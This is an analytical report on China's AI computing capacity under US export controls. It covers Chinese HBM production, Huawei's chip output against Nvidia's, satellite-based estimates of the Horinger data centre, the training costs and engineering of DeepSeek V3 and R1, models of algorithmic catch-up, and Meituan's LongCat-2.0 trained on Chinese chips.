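CXMT's progress in late 2026 has been slow. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that it had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, relays a Reuters report that at the end of October CXMT planned to start production within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with around 70% at the South Korean company SK Hynix. At a 25% yield, CXMT needs almost three times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same amount of working memory. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, attributes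 the decision to start despite the low yields to China's memory shortage, which restrictions on imported equipment make harder to fix.

*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as late as 25 November. Yet Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips using Chinese HBM. Chinese factories may have delivered more than outsiders can see, Huawei may be using foreign memory, or the figure may be too high. If the figure were zero, Huawei's total for 2026 would fall by only 14%. The projections for later years would be affected more, because they rely on CXMT's expansion.

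### Chinese HBM alone

Epoch AI also considers how far behind Nvidia Huawei would be if it had only Chinese-made HBM. It splits the gap into two factors, the amount of usable HBM each company gets and the computing power its chips have per gigabyte. Huawei's 950DT, in the 96 GB version that Epoch AI expects this year, has one H100e of computing power for every 190 GB of HBM, while Nvidia's 2026 chips have one for about every 70 GB.

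| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

CXMT's expansion should shrink the memory gap between 2026 and 2028, but Nvidia will then be selling Rubin Ultra, which does far more computation per gigabyte of memory. Huawei ends up at about 1 million H100e a year and Nvidia at nearly 100 million. The export controls that matter most also change. In 2026 Huawei mainly lacks memory, so the HBM rule and the limits on memory-making tools constrain it most. By 2028 it increasingly lacks fast processors because of the lithography controls. Huawei could stretch its memory supply by putting less on each chip,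 but it would then need more processor wafers from SMIC, whose factories are already nearly full.

The 200-fold gap for 2026 overstates China's disadvantage because the calculation excludes the 950PR. That chip doesn't use HBM, but its memory probably comes from China too. Including it raises the output of chips with Chinese memory to about 500,000 H100e and narrows the gap to about 46-fold.

H100-equivalents don't reflect the 950PR's slow memory, so bandwidth should be compared too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also cautions against relying on peak operations alone. Huawei's disadvantage in bandwidth is only about a third as large as its disadvantage in arithmetic, because its HBM chips have as much bandwidth per gigabyte as Nvidia's current ones. If all the memory sources in the first table are counted, Huawei's 2026 chips have about as much bandwidth as 1.2 million H100s,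 or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's total. Huawei is therefore somewhat closer to Nvidia in generating answers than in pre-training, but still far behind in both.

The 2028 figures are very uncertain projections. Nvidia hasn't settled how much memory Rubin Ultra will have. Reports range from 192 GB to 1 TB per chip, and Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei presented a faster version of its roadmap in September 2026. But even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's output is more than 20 times Huawei's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get domestically in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. In a very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, when Nvidia will presumably be making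 far more than the 100 million projected for 2028.

### Buyers who have to wait

Even customers with enough money can't get Huawei's chips quickly. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeds what it can make (Shilov, 2026). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models, but the schedule depends on how many Huawei can produce, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TechNode (2026). That order is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

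The Chinese government has plenty of money for computing. It is drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion on data centres over five years, with at least 80% of the technology coming from Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (2026). In 2026 this spending mostly adds to the orders waiting to be filled, but over time spending on that scale should pay for more memory and chip factories, which would loosen the limit on chip output.

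### Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate its size from satellite images. They count the cooling units on the roofs and calculate how much heat these can remove, which shows roughly how much computing equipment the buildings can hold. Four buildings have dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of computing equipment. Signs such as water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades suggest that three of them are running. Assuming that Huawei filled the buildings with the chips it was selling about four months earlier, Cottier and Bye estimate that they hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

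Huawei's Horinger data centre has an estimated computing capacity of 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Nobody has published a count of the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of the computing equipment now running at 170 MW and the capital cost at $6.4 billion. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to bring the campus to 104,000 H100e in December 2026, and a fifth to bring it to 141,000 in early 2028.

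The largest American site is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX's AI business. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates its computing capacity at 1.11 million H100e, its power at 946 MW and its cost at $35.8 billion.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100e | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| H100e per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
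| Cost per H100e | $79,000 | $32,000 |

Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity (confidence interval 3% to 13%) and needs about 2.5 times as much electricity per H100e. Its cost per H100e is also 2.5 times as high, but this is weak evidence. Both sites come to about $38 million per megawatt, so Epoch AI probably estimated cost from power, in which case the cost difference only reflects the difference in power use.

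Even if the cost ratio is right, cost is a smaller obstacle than chip supply. At Horinger's cost per H100e, a Chinese copy of Colossus 2 would cost about $88 billion, which a government planning to spend $295 billion could afford. But it would need about 1.46 million Ascend 910Cs, and Huawei had sold 907,000 in total by the end of March 2026, according to the estimate Cottier and Bye use.

Horinger can still train a large model. Its chips have a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or half that, 8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, on 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes

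10<sup>26</sup> / (8 × 10<sup>19</sup> × 0.3) ≈ 4.2 million seconds

which is about 48 days if nothing breaks. If the cluster is running only 90% of the time, the run takes 54 days. With the low end of the confidence interval for the number of chips, the 48 days become 108, and with the high end they become 28. The calculation also treats buildings in two separate zones as a single cluster, which would need very fast links between them.

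A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is feasible at Horinger, but it would take up the whole campus for about 48 days. At the same utilisation, Colossus 2 would finish the run in three and a half days. In 48 days it could do 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, nearly 14 times as much, so the controls affect the capability ceiling much more than whether a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is feasible.

The 30% utilisation is an assumption that depends heavily on software. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026), Shan and Patel, who tested the 950PR, describe Huawei's software as already mature and expect DeepSeek to be using mainly Huawei's system by 2027 or 2028. If they are right, Huawei's utilisation could come close to Nvidia's. But even doubling it would leave Horinger at about a seventh of Colossus 2.

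The best Chinese developers may also have more computing power than Horinger provides. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes another site in Inner Mongolia that might belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It also uses Ascend 910Cs, has an estimated 123,000 H100e, and could do the same run in about 32 days. Epoch AI projects that the site will grow to 388,000 H100e by the third quarter of 2027, which would cut the time to 10 days, but that growth would take about 350,000 more 910Cs, four-fifths of the number Huawei is making in 2026.

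### Larger linked systems

Huawei competes best with Nvidia in linking chips together. Nvidia links 72 processors in one rack, where each can send data to any other at 900 gigabytes per second, but the speed drops to 100 between racks. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs to each other across 16 racks at about 400 gigabytes per second. According to SemiAnalysis, each 910C has a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but the whole system does 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, almost twice as many as Nvidia's rack. SemiAnalysis considers Huawei arguably a generation ahead in this kind of linking.

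The next version, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, has 8,192 chips, too many for Huawei to give every pair a full-speed connection. Huawei arranges them in racks of 64 and groups of 1,024, so data going to a distant chip shares links with other traffic. Performance depends on the software keeping most traffic local. The system might suit mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, because it can spread the parts of the model over many chips. Huawei hasn't published network measurements showing how the SuperPoD performs under heavy traffic.

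Linking chips can raise utilisation and lets weak chips run models that wouldn't fit on a smaller system, but it doesn't produce more chips. A SuperPoD of 8,192 Ascend 950s has about 4,100 H100e, as much as 23 Nvidia B300 racks. All the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill 39 SuperPoDs.

### Claims of gigawatt sites

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing one anonymous person, that Z.AI had finished a 1-gigawatt data centre using only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. The same person said that Z.AI now has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* takes the data centre as a sign that China's effort to work around the controls is succeeding, but adds that Z.AI hasn't confirmed the report.

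If Z.AI's site were full, it would cast serious doubt on the estimates above. At Horinger's efficiency, a gigawatt of computing equipment would provide about 476,000 H100e, nearly six times as much as Horinger, and would need around 630,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 40% of all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Cottier and Bye searched for large AI data centres across China's main hubs and found only two that were likely to match or exceed Horinger, the VNET site and another Huawei campus at Wuhu. They may have missed Z.AI's site, whose location is not public, but more likely it is still mostly empty. Tom's Hardware also notes that China can put up a gigawatt building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. Several clusters of 10,000 chips would be enough for a lot of training, but each would have only about 7,600 H100e if it used 910Cs.

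The same caution applies to the campus that the Chinese energy company Envision completed in Ulanqab in August 2026. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) gives its capacity as up to one million AI chips, which is the number it could hold, not the number installed. A million chips would be two-thirds of what Huawei is on course to make in 2026.

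## Training on weakened Nvidia chips: DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The models that made many people doubt the controls were trained on American chips. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company funded by a hedge fund, released V3, a general-purpose language model. It had trained V3 on H800s, chips Nvidia had altered to comply with the 2022 rule, at a stated cost of $5.6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering and came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%.

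### The V3 training run

The $5.6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
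| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Pre-training took about 54 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. The total is an estimate of what renting the chips for one successful run would cost. DeepSeek states that it leaves out earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per token for each active parameter, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a thirtieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> run in the earlier examples. The H800 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so 2.664 million chip-hours could have delivered at most 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations on 16-bit numbers. Utilisation was therefore about 35%, the same as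 assumed earlier for a cluster of H100-class chips. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate that a model like V3 needs about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. V3's low cost is therefore consistent with the known relations between a model's size and its training cost.

### What Nvidia cut and how DeepSeek made up for it

DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) report in a later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, that Nvidia cut the speed of the H800's links to the other chips in its server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also slowed the chip's arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which language models hardly use.

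The links matter because V3 doesn't fit on one chip. Its parameters take up about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits each, and an H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Engineers split the model over many chips, which must exchange intermediate results at every step, so slower links leave the chips idle more of the time.

V3 uses a mixture-of-experts design. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and one more that all tokens share. A router sends each token to only eight of the 256. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. The drawback is that each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its eight experts, and the results have to come back. DeepSeek found that, without countermeasures, this took about as long as the arithmetic.

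DeepSeek spread each set of 256 experts over eight servers with eight chips each. Without a limit, the router might pick experts in eight different servers, and the token's data would cross the slow network between servers eight times. DeepSeek therefore restricted the router to four servers per token. The data crosses the network once for each server, and links inside the server then pass it on to the right chips. Even on an H800, these links are about three to four times as fast as the network.

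A scheduling method called DualPipe overlaps communication between chips with arithmetic, so that each chip computes on one batch of data while the results of another are in transit. If each takes one second, overlapping them cuts the total from two seconds to one. To do this, the engineers had to reserve up to 20 of each chip's processing blocks for handling traffic, which left fewer for arithmetic. They also avoided splitting single multiplications between chips, a common technique that needs the bandwidth Nvidia had removed.

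DeepSeek trained V3 using 8-bit numbers, which the H800 multiplies twice as fast as 16-bit numbers and stores in half the memory. But 8 bits cover a narrow range of values, so one very large number can wipe out the detail in all the others that share its scale. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale, for example every 128 × 128 block of parameters. The chip also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in a test. To limit these errors, V3's training software moves the running sum to a 32-bit register after every 128 products. The most sensitive steps, including attention, stay at higher precision. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the model's training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run. The speedup was less than the theoretical factor of two, and V3's training reached only about 17%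 of the H800's peak 8-bit speed.

To write each new token, a language model uses information about all the earlier ones, which it keeps in memory and rereads every time. Long conversations therefore use a lot of memory and bandwidth. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention reduces this by storing a short compressed vector for each token and reconstructing the rest when needed. V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, V3 stores 7 gigabytes instead of 52. This mostly lowers the cost of inference. It helps training mainly in the later stages, when the model generates many attempts at problems.

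Only the scheduling work makes up for the slower links. Mixture of experts, 8-bit arithmetic and compressed attention save money on any chip, including an unrestricted H100, and DeepSeek published all of them. The 2022 rule therefore raised the cost of V3, probably by a small amount, because working around it took months of engineering and part of each chip's computing capacity.

### What R1 added

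R1 and V3 share the same pre-trained model but differ in the second stage of training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes how DeepSeek gave the pre-trained V3 problems with checkable answers and reinforced the attempts that reached the right answer. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a US high-school mathematics competition during training. Its output was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English, so DeepSeek built R1 with additional training stages.

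The *Nature* article gives the cost in its supplementary material. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer version of the paper, calculates it the same way as for V3. Training on 512 H800s took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and another 80 hours for R1, and creating some of the training data took 5,000 chip-hours. The total is 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. This is about 5% of the V3 figure, and it excludes the training of V3 itself and the trials on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on older Nvidia A100s.

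The $294,000 is thus the cost of adding reasoning to a strong existing model. R1 beat o1 on a set of programming problems (65.9% against 63.4%), came slightly behind on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%), and was far behind on short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%). Factual recall depends heavily on pre-training, so a developer with less computing power would likely fall short there.

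### The case that efficiency defeats the controls

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written within weeks of R1's release, repeats a claim that spread at the time, that $5.6 million was a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. If a Chinese company can match American models on weakened chips for a fiftieth of the money, withholding chips seems pointless. Brookings argued more carefully in 2026 that Chinese companies can work around the controls by innovating in model design and other parts of the system.

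Some people go further and argue that scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gives this some support in The Low Down's unofficial translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, where he says that American companies never learned to control costs because they didn't have to.

DeepSeek trained both models on H800s, although the Brookings commentary also says that Nvidia's H20 powered DeepSeek's breakthrough. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the stricter 2023 rule, has only about 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed. At the same utilisation, pre-training V3 on 2,048 H20s would have taken about a year. Finishing in 54 days would have required 14,000 H20s, a much larger and more expensive cluster.

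The H800 was also probably legal when DeepSeek bought it, as Dario Amodei points out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, and supports strict controls. He wrote the essay days after R1's release. If DeepSeek bought its H800s legally, V3 is a test of the 2022 rule, which BIS had replaced more than a year before the model came out.

Amodei mainly argues that V3 was roughly as cheap as the trend predicted. He says that Anthropic spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he says is 7 to 10 months older than V3 and still considers better. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. He also supposes that V3 was a factor of two behind the American models on the cost curve, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal.

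Amodei's argument depends heavily on his guess that costs fall fourfold a year. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, short of the eight times that his trend predicts, which fits his conclusion. But his own team's 2020 estimate was 1.68-fold a year, for algorithms alone. At that rate, the trend would predict a model 3.4 times cheaper, and V3 would have beaten it comfortably. V3 would be exactly on trend at a rate of about 2.7-fold a year. If one accepts his numbers, they do rule out the factor of fifty.

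DeepSeek also had far more chips than it used for V3. Amodei cites a report that it owned 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion, and guesses that the large American companies had two to three times as many. Nobody has confirmed the number, and the chips were a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s, so together they were much slower than 50,000 H100s. Still, V3's final run would have used a very small part of the year's computing, since even 20,000 chips provide 175 million chip-hours a year and the run took 2.8 million.

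In July 2024, before V3 existed, Liang said in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the world's best for the same result, with model design and training accounting for a factor of two and data for another factor of two.

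DeepSeek's network for V3 supports his complaint. Zhao and colleagues write that it could have connected 16,384 chips, but that DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". Training on all 16,384 for the same 54 days would have used 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. On the chips it installed, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have taken four and a half years. Installing so few seems at odds with the reported 50,000 chips. Perhaps most of those were being used for experiments and customers, or arrived too late, or the reported number was too high.

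### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had worked out the general theory a year before V3. A developer invests *i* dollars in computing power. The price of hardware turns the dollars into a number of operations, *b* = *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*), and the quality of the algorithms turns the operations into performance:

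*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*b*) = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that reaching any fixed performance takes less and less money, so more developers can do it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model every year, including for the richest developers. A follower can therefore match last year's best model and still be behind this year's.

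Chip controls affect *f*<sub>h</sub> by making each operation more expensive, and a quantity limit caps *b* whatever the budget. The controls do little about *f*<sub>a</sub>, because algorithms spread through papers, open models and people who change jobs. V3 improved *f*<sub>a</sub>, with help from chips whose *f*<sub>h</sub> the controls had barely affected.

Suppose a leader can spend 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on a training run and a follower 10<sup>25</sup>, and that algorithms get four times better each year for both. After one year, the follower's run is worth 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> of the original FLOP, and after 20 months it is worth 10<sup>26</sup>. The follower then has a model as good as the one the leader could train at the start. But the leader's run is now worth 10<sup>27</sup>, so the tenfold gap remains. If the gap is *G* and the value of a run grows by a factor of *g* each year for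 both sides, the follower trails by

*t* = ln *G* / ln *g* years

Other assumptions change the result a lot. The table keeps the fourfold yearly gain from algorithms and varies the rest.

| Assumption | Gap after two years | How far the follower trails after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side adds computing power | 10-fold | 20 months |
| Both triple their computing power every year | 10-fold | 11 months |
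| Only the leader triples it | 90-fold | 22 months |
| Neither adds any, but the follower alone gains a one-off factor of 3 | 3.3-fold | 10 months |

The third row is the most worrying for a Chinese developer under a quantity limit. After two years the delay has hardly changed, because the follower is still matching models from before the leader's expansion, but after five years the delay is 38 months.

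Pilz and colleagues discuss several conditions under which leaders lose their advantage. The most important is a performance ceiling. Classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and extra computing power doesn't help, so followers catch up completely. Liang told investors in 2026 that he saw no such ceiling for language models in general, according to The Low Down. Leaders may also protect their advantage by keeping their discoveries secret. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American developers can use its ideas on more chips, while DeepSeek has to rediscover any that they keep secret.

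### How fast efficiency improves, and what it takes

The follower's delay depends on the yearly gain, and estimates of that range widely. The last column assumes a constant tenfold gap.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Follower trails by |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's team, 2020, algorithms only | 1.68-fold | 53 months |
| Image classifiers 2012–2022, algorithms only | 2.5-fold | 30 months |
| Matching GPT-3, 2020–2022, in dollars | 3.2-fold | 24 months |
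| Image classifiers 2017–2021, in dollars | 3.8-fold | 21 months |
| Amodei's guess, January 2025 | 4-fold | 20 months |

The second, third and fourth rows follow from figures that Pilz and colleagues collected. The dollar estimates include gains from cheaper hardware, which a company under export controls only partly gets. The highest estimate is also the newest, and it is a guess by an interested party. The better evidence for 2025 and 2026 concerns particular models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in total to train R1, against a speculative 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for o1. It also cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens.

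Epoch AI argues that an efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, and it considers three ways this could happen. Followers might invent better methods faster, but Epoch AI doubts this because leading companies also have talented researchers and have more chips to test ideas on. Followers might copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can copy too. Or followers might train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch AI thinks this could cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold (the fourth row of the earlier table), but weakly guesses that it can't make up for a tenfold gap. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.AI, combined.

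There is more disagreement about whether a chip shortage also slows the search for better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* looked at 36 innovations in the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible if every developer had been limited to eight H100s, a far harsher limit than any export control. But the compute needed for the more demanding innovations has doubled every year, and the study counts innovations without considering how much each one contributes.

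Epoch AI finds that most of the computing power at AI companies goes to experiments, and that MiniMax and Z.AI spend much more on these than on final training runs. Trying an idea on a small model takes little computing power, but a developer has to test many ideas, and some only prove useful at large scale.

DeepSeek's 8-bit training shows how much compute it can take to test a new technique. Zhao and colleagues describe a policy of testing each technique on small models, then tuning it briefly at large scale and including it in a single full run. The larger of the two test models for 8-bit training resembled DeepSeek-V2, which takes 155 billion operations per token. Training it on a trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, roughly 4% of what V3 needed by the same method of counting. A 16-bit run for comparison doubles that to 8%. A dozen such tests, each with its comparison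 run, would use about as much compute as V3, which would be a significant burden for a company with 2,000 chips but not for one with 100,000.

Liang spoke about the gap at a closed meeting with investors in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. An institution that invested in DeepSeek confirmed to 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, that it was genuine. *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that he put DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 H-equivalents, apparently meaning H100s. He said the company had a twentieth of the Americans' computing power and was 12 to 18 months behind them. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives the range as six to 18 months and adds that Liang blamed computing power, not talent.

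Liang was raising money, and a shortage of chips is a more flattering explanation than a shortage of ability. In The Low Down's translation, he also says that DeepSeek lacks high-quality labelled data for post-training, and that the bottleneck there is time. More chips would not remove that constraint. His supply of chips is also not fixed. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports from the same transcript that Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, about 8,000 H100e.

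If both figures are right, the gap has grown a great deal since January 2025, when Amodei guessed it was a factor of two to three and predicted that the controls would widen it. The comparisons may not use the same measure, though. If better algorithms bring a fourfold gain each year and neither side adds chips, a twentyfold gap would put DeepSeek 26 months behind. If both sides also tripled their computing power each year, it would be about 14 months behind, in the middle of Liang's range.

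## Training on Chinese chips: Meituan's LongCat-2.0

LongCat-2.0 is the best evidence on whether a Chinese developer could train models without American chips. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released the 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 30 June 2026 and reports pre-training it from scratch on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are no evidence on this question because DeepSeek trained them on American chips.

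### Earlier runs on Ascend chips

More than 90% of the 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 used Western chips for training, by Blablová and Rahman's count. Spark 3.5, which the speech-recognition company iFlytek released in January 2024, was reportedly the first trained on Chinese hardware alone. Huawei sent several hundred people to help, and at the peak more than a thousand engineers were working on the problem at iFlytek's headquarters, according to *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 数智前线.

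iFlytek needed the help mostly because of software. A developer doesn't program a chip directly but calls on a library of ready-made routines, known as operators, for steps such as multiplying two tables of numbers or adding up results from many chips. Nvidia's library, CUDA, had a twelve-year head start on Huawei's, which is called CANN and dates from 2019. Developers complain that CANN has many bugs, poor documentation and frequent crashes, and Blablová and Rahman add that few outside tools work with it. A crash is a nuisance when a chip is answering one user's question. In a training run it can stop thousands of other chips.

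All the training runs that Huawei had disclosed as of July 2025 used several thousand chips, far fewer than the largest American runs. One of Huawei's runs trained Pangu Ultra on about 6,000 Ascend chips. After tuning, it reached 30% utilisation, a figure that *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) uses in its analysis of LongCat. That is close to the 35% that DeepSeek got from its H800s, but Huawei's engineers know their own chips better than any customer does.

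DeepSeek seems to have had less success. In August 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing anonymous sources, reported that the company had tried to train R2, its planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips but had gone back to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems. A month earlier, Blablová and Rahman had come across a social media rumour that R2 had been successfully trained on Ascend 910Bs, but found no confirmation.

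DeepSeek's next flagship, V4-Pro, is consistent with the reported failure. The model, released in April 2026, used Chinese chips only for inference, according to Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*. Reuters reported that Ascend chips had done some of V4's training, but that could refer to post-training. In June 2026 a different group, from Shenzhen and including Huawei, post-trained V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs for more than 1,500 steps without interruption, at above 30% utilisation, according to 赵 (2026), in *三年蛰伏、匿名冲榜杀进全球前三，美团龙猫2.0能否改写“万亿级”参数模型国产算力新叙事？*. The group started from a finished model, though, and pre-training takes much longer.

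### How much computation LongCat-2.0 took

The model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, gives most of what is needed for an estimate. LongCat-2.0 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for a typical token, and it trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per token for each active parameter gives

6 × (48 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (35 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

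That is three times as much compute as V3 used and a tenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> run in the earlier examples. If every parameter had been active for every token, the total would have been 33 times as large. The formula leaves out attention, routing and communication, so the result is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

Turning this into days takes several more numbers, and Meituan has not published all of them.

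| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters and tokens | 48 billion; over 35 trillion | Meituan |
| Number of chips | over 50,000 | Meituan, as reported by 数智前线 |
| Chip type | Ascend 910B | inference by Tech Buzz China and Cunningham |
| Peak 16-bit speed of that chip | 376 trillion operations per second | Blablová and Rahman |
| Utilisation | 30% | Huawei's Pangu Ultra run |
| Share of time the run makes progress | 40% to 75% | assumption by Tech Buzz China and Cunningham |

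At 30% utilisation, 50,000 of these chips would take about 21 days to finish the run without interruption. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate about 33 days after allowing for failures, restarts and delays, which implies the run was making progress roughly 63% of the time. Their range for that percentage gives a total of 28 to 52 days.

They also write that Meituan hasn't disclosed how long the run took. But 数智前线 reports that, according to Meituan's launch material, pre-training took a little over a month. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports that the cluster's steady output was more than a trillion tokens a day. At exactly one trillion a day, 35 trillion tokens would take 35 days. The estimate of 33 days therefore looks right, although these checks also rely on Meituan's claims.

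A cluster of 50,000 910Bs that finishes training in 33 to 35 days delivers 18% to 19% of its combined peak, but it is less certain how much of the shortfall comes from slow chips and how much from lost time. The chips could have run at 30% of peak and lost more than a third of the time, or run at 19% and hardly ever stopped. The second is a serious possibility, because the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives an availability of 98.48% for the cluster that trained Meituan's previous large model on 20 trillion tokens, though that cluster may have used other chips.

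### Which chips these were

Meituan has never named its supplier, but Shen notes that it mentioned using Huawei's library for communication between chips, and 数智前线 reports that the cluster consisted of Ascend chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that they were 910Bs because Meituan described its chips as having less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes. The 910B has 64 gigabytes, while the 910C has 128 and both versions of the 950 have more than 80.

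The chip could instead be the 910C. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, published by xyzlabs, makes the case for it by pointing out that each of the 910C's two dies has 64 gigabytes, so an engineer who counts each die as a chip would also describe one with less than 80 gigabytes. The layout of the cluster supports this. Meituan grouped its machines into units of up to 48, and 48 machines with the usual eight chips each hold 384 chips, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which uses 910Cs.

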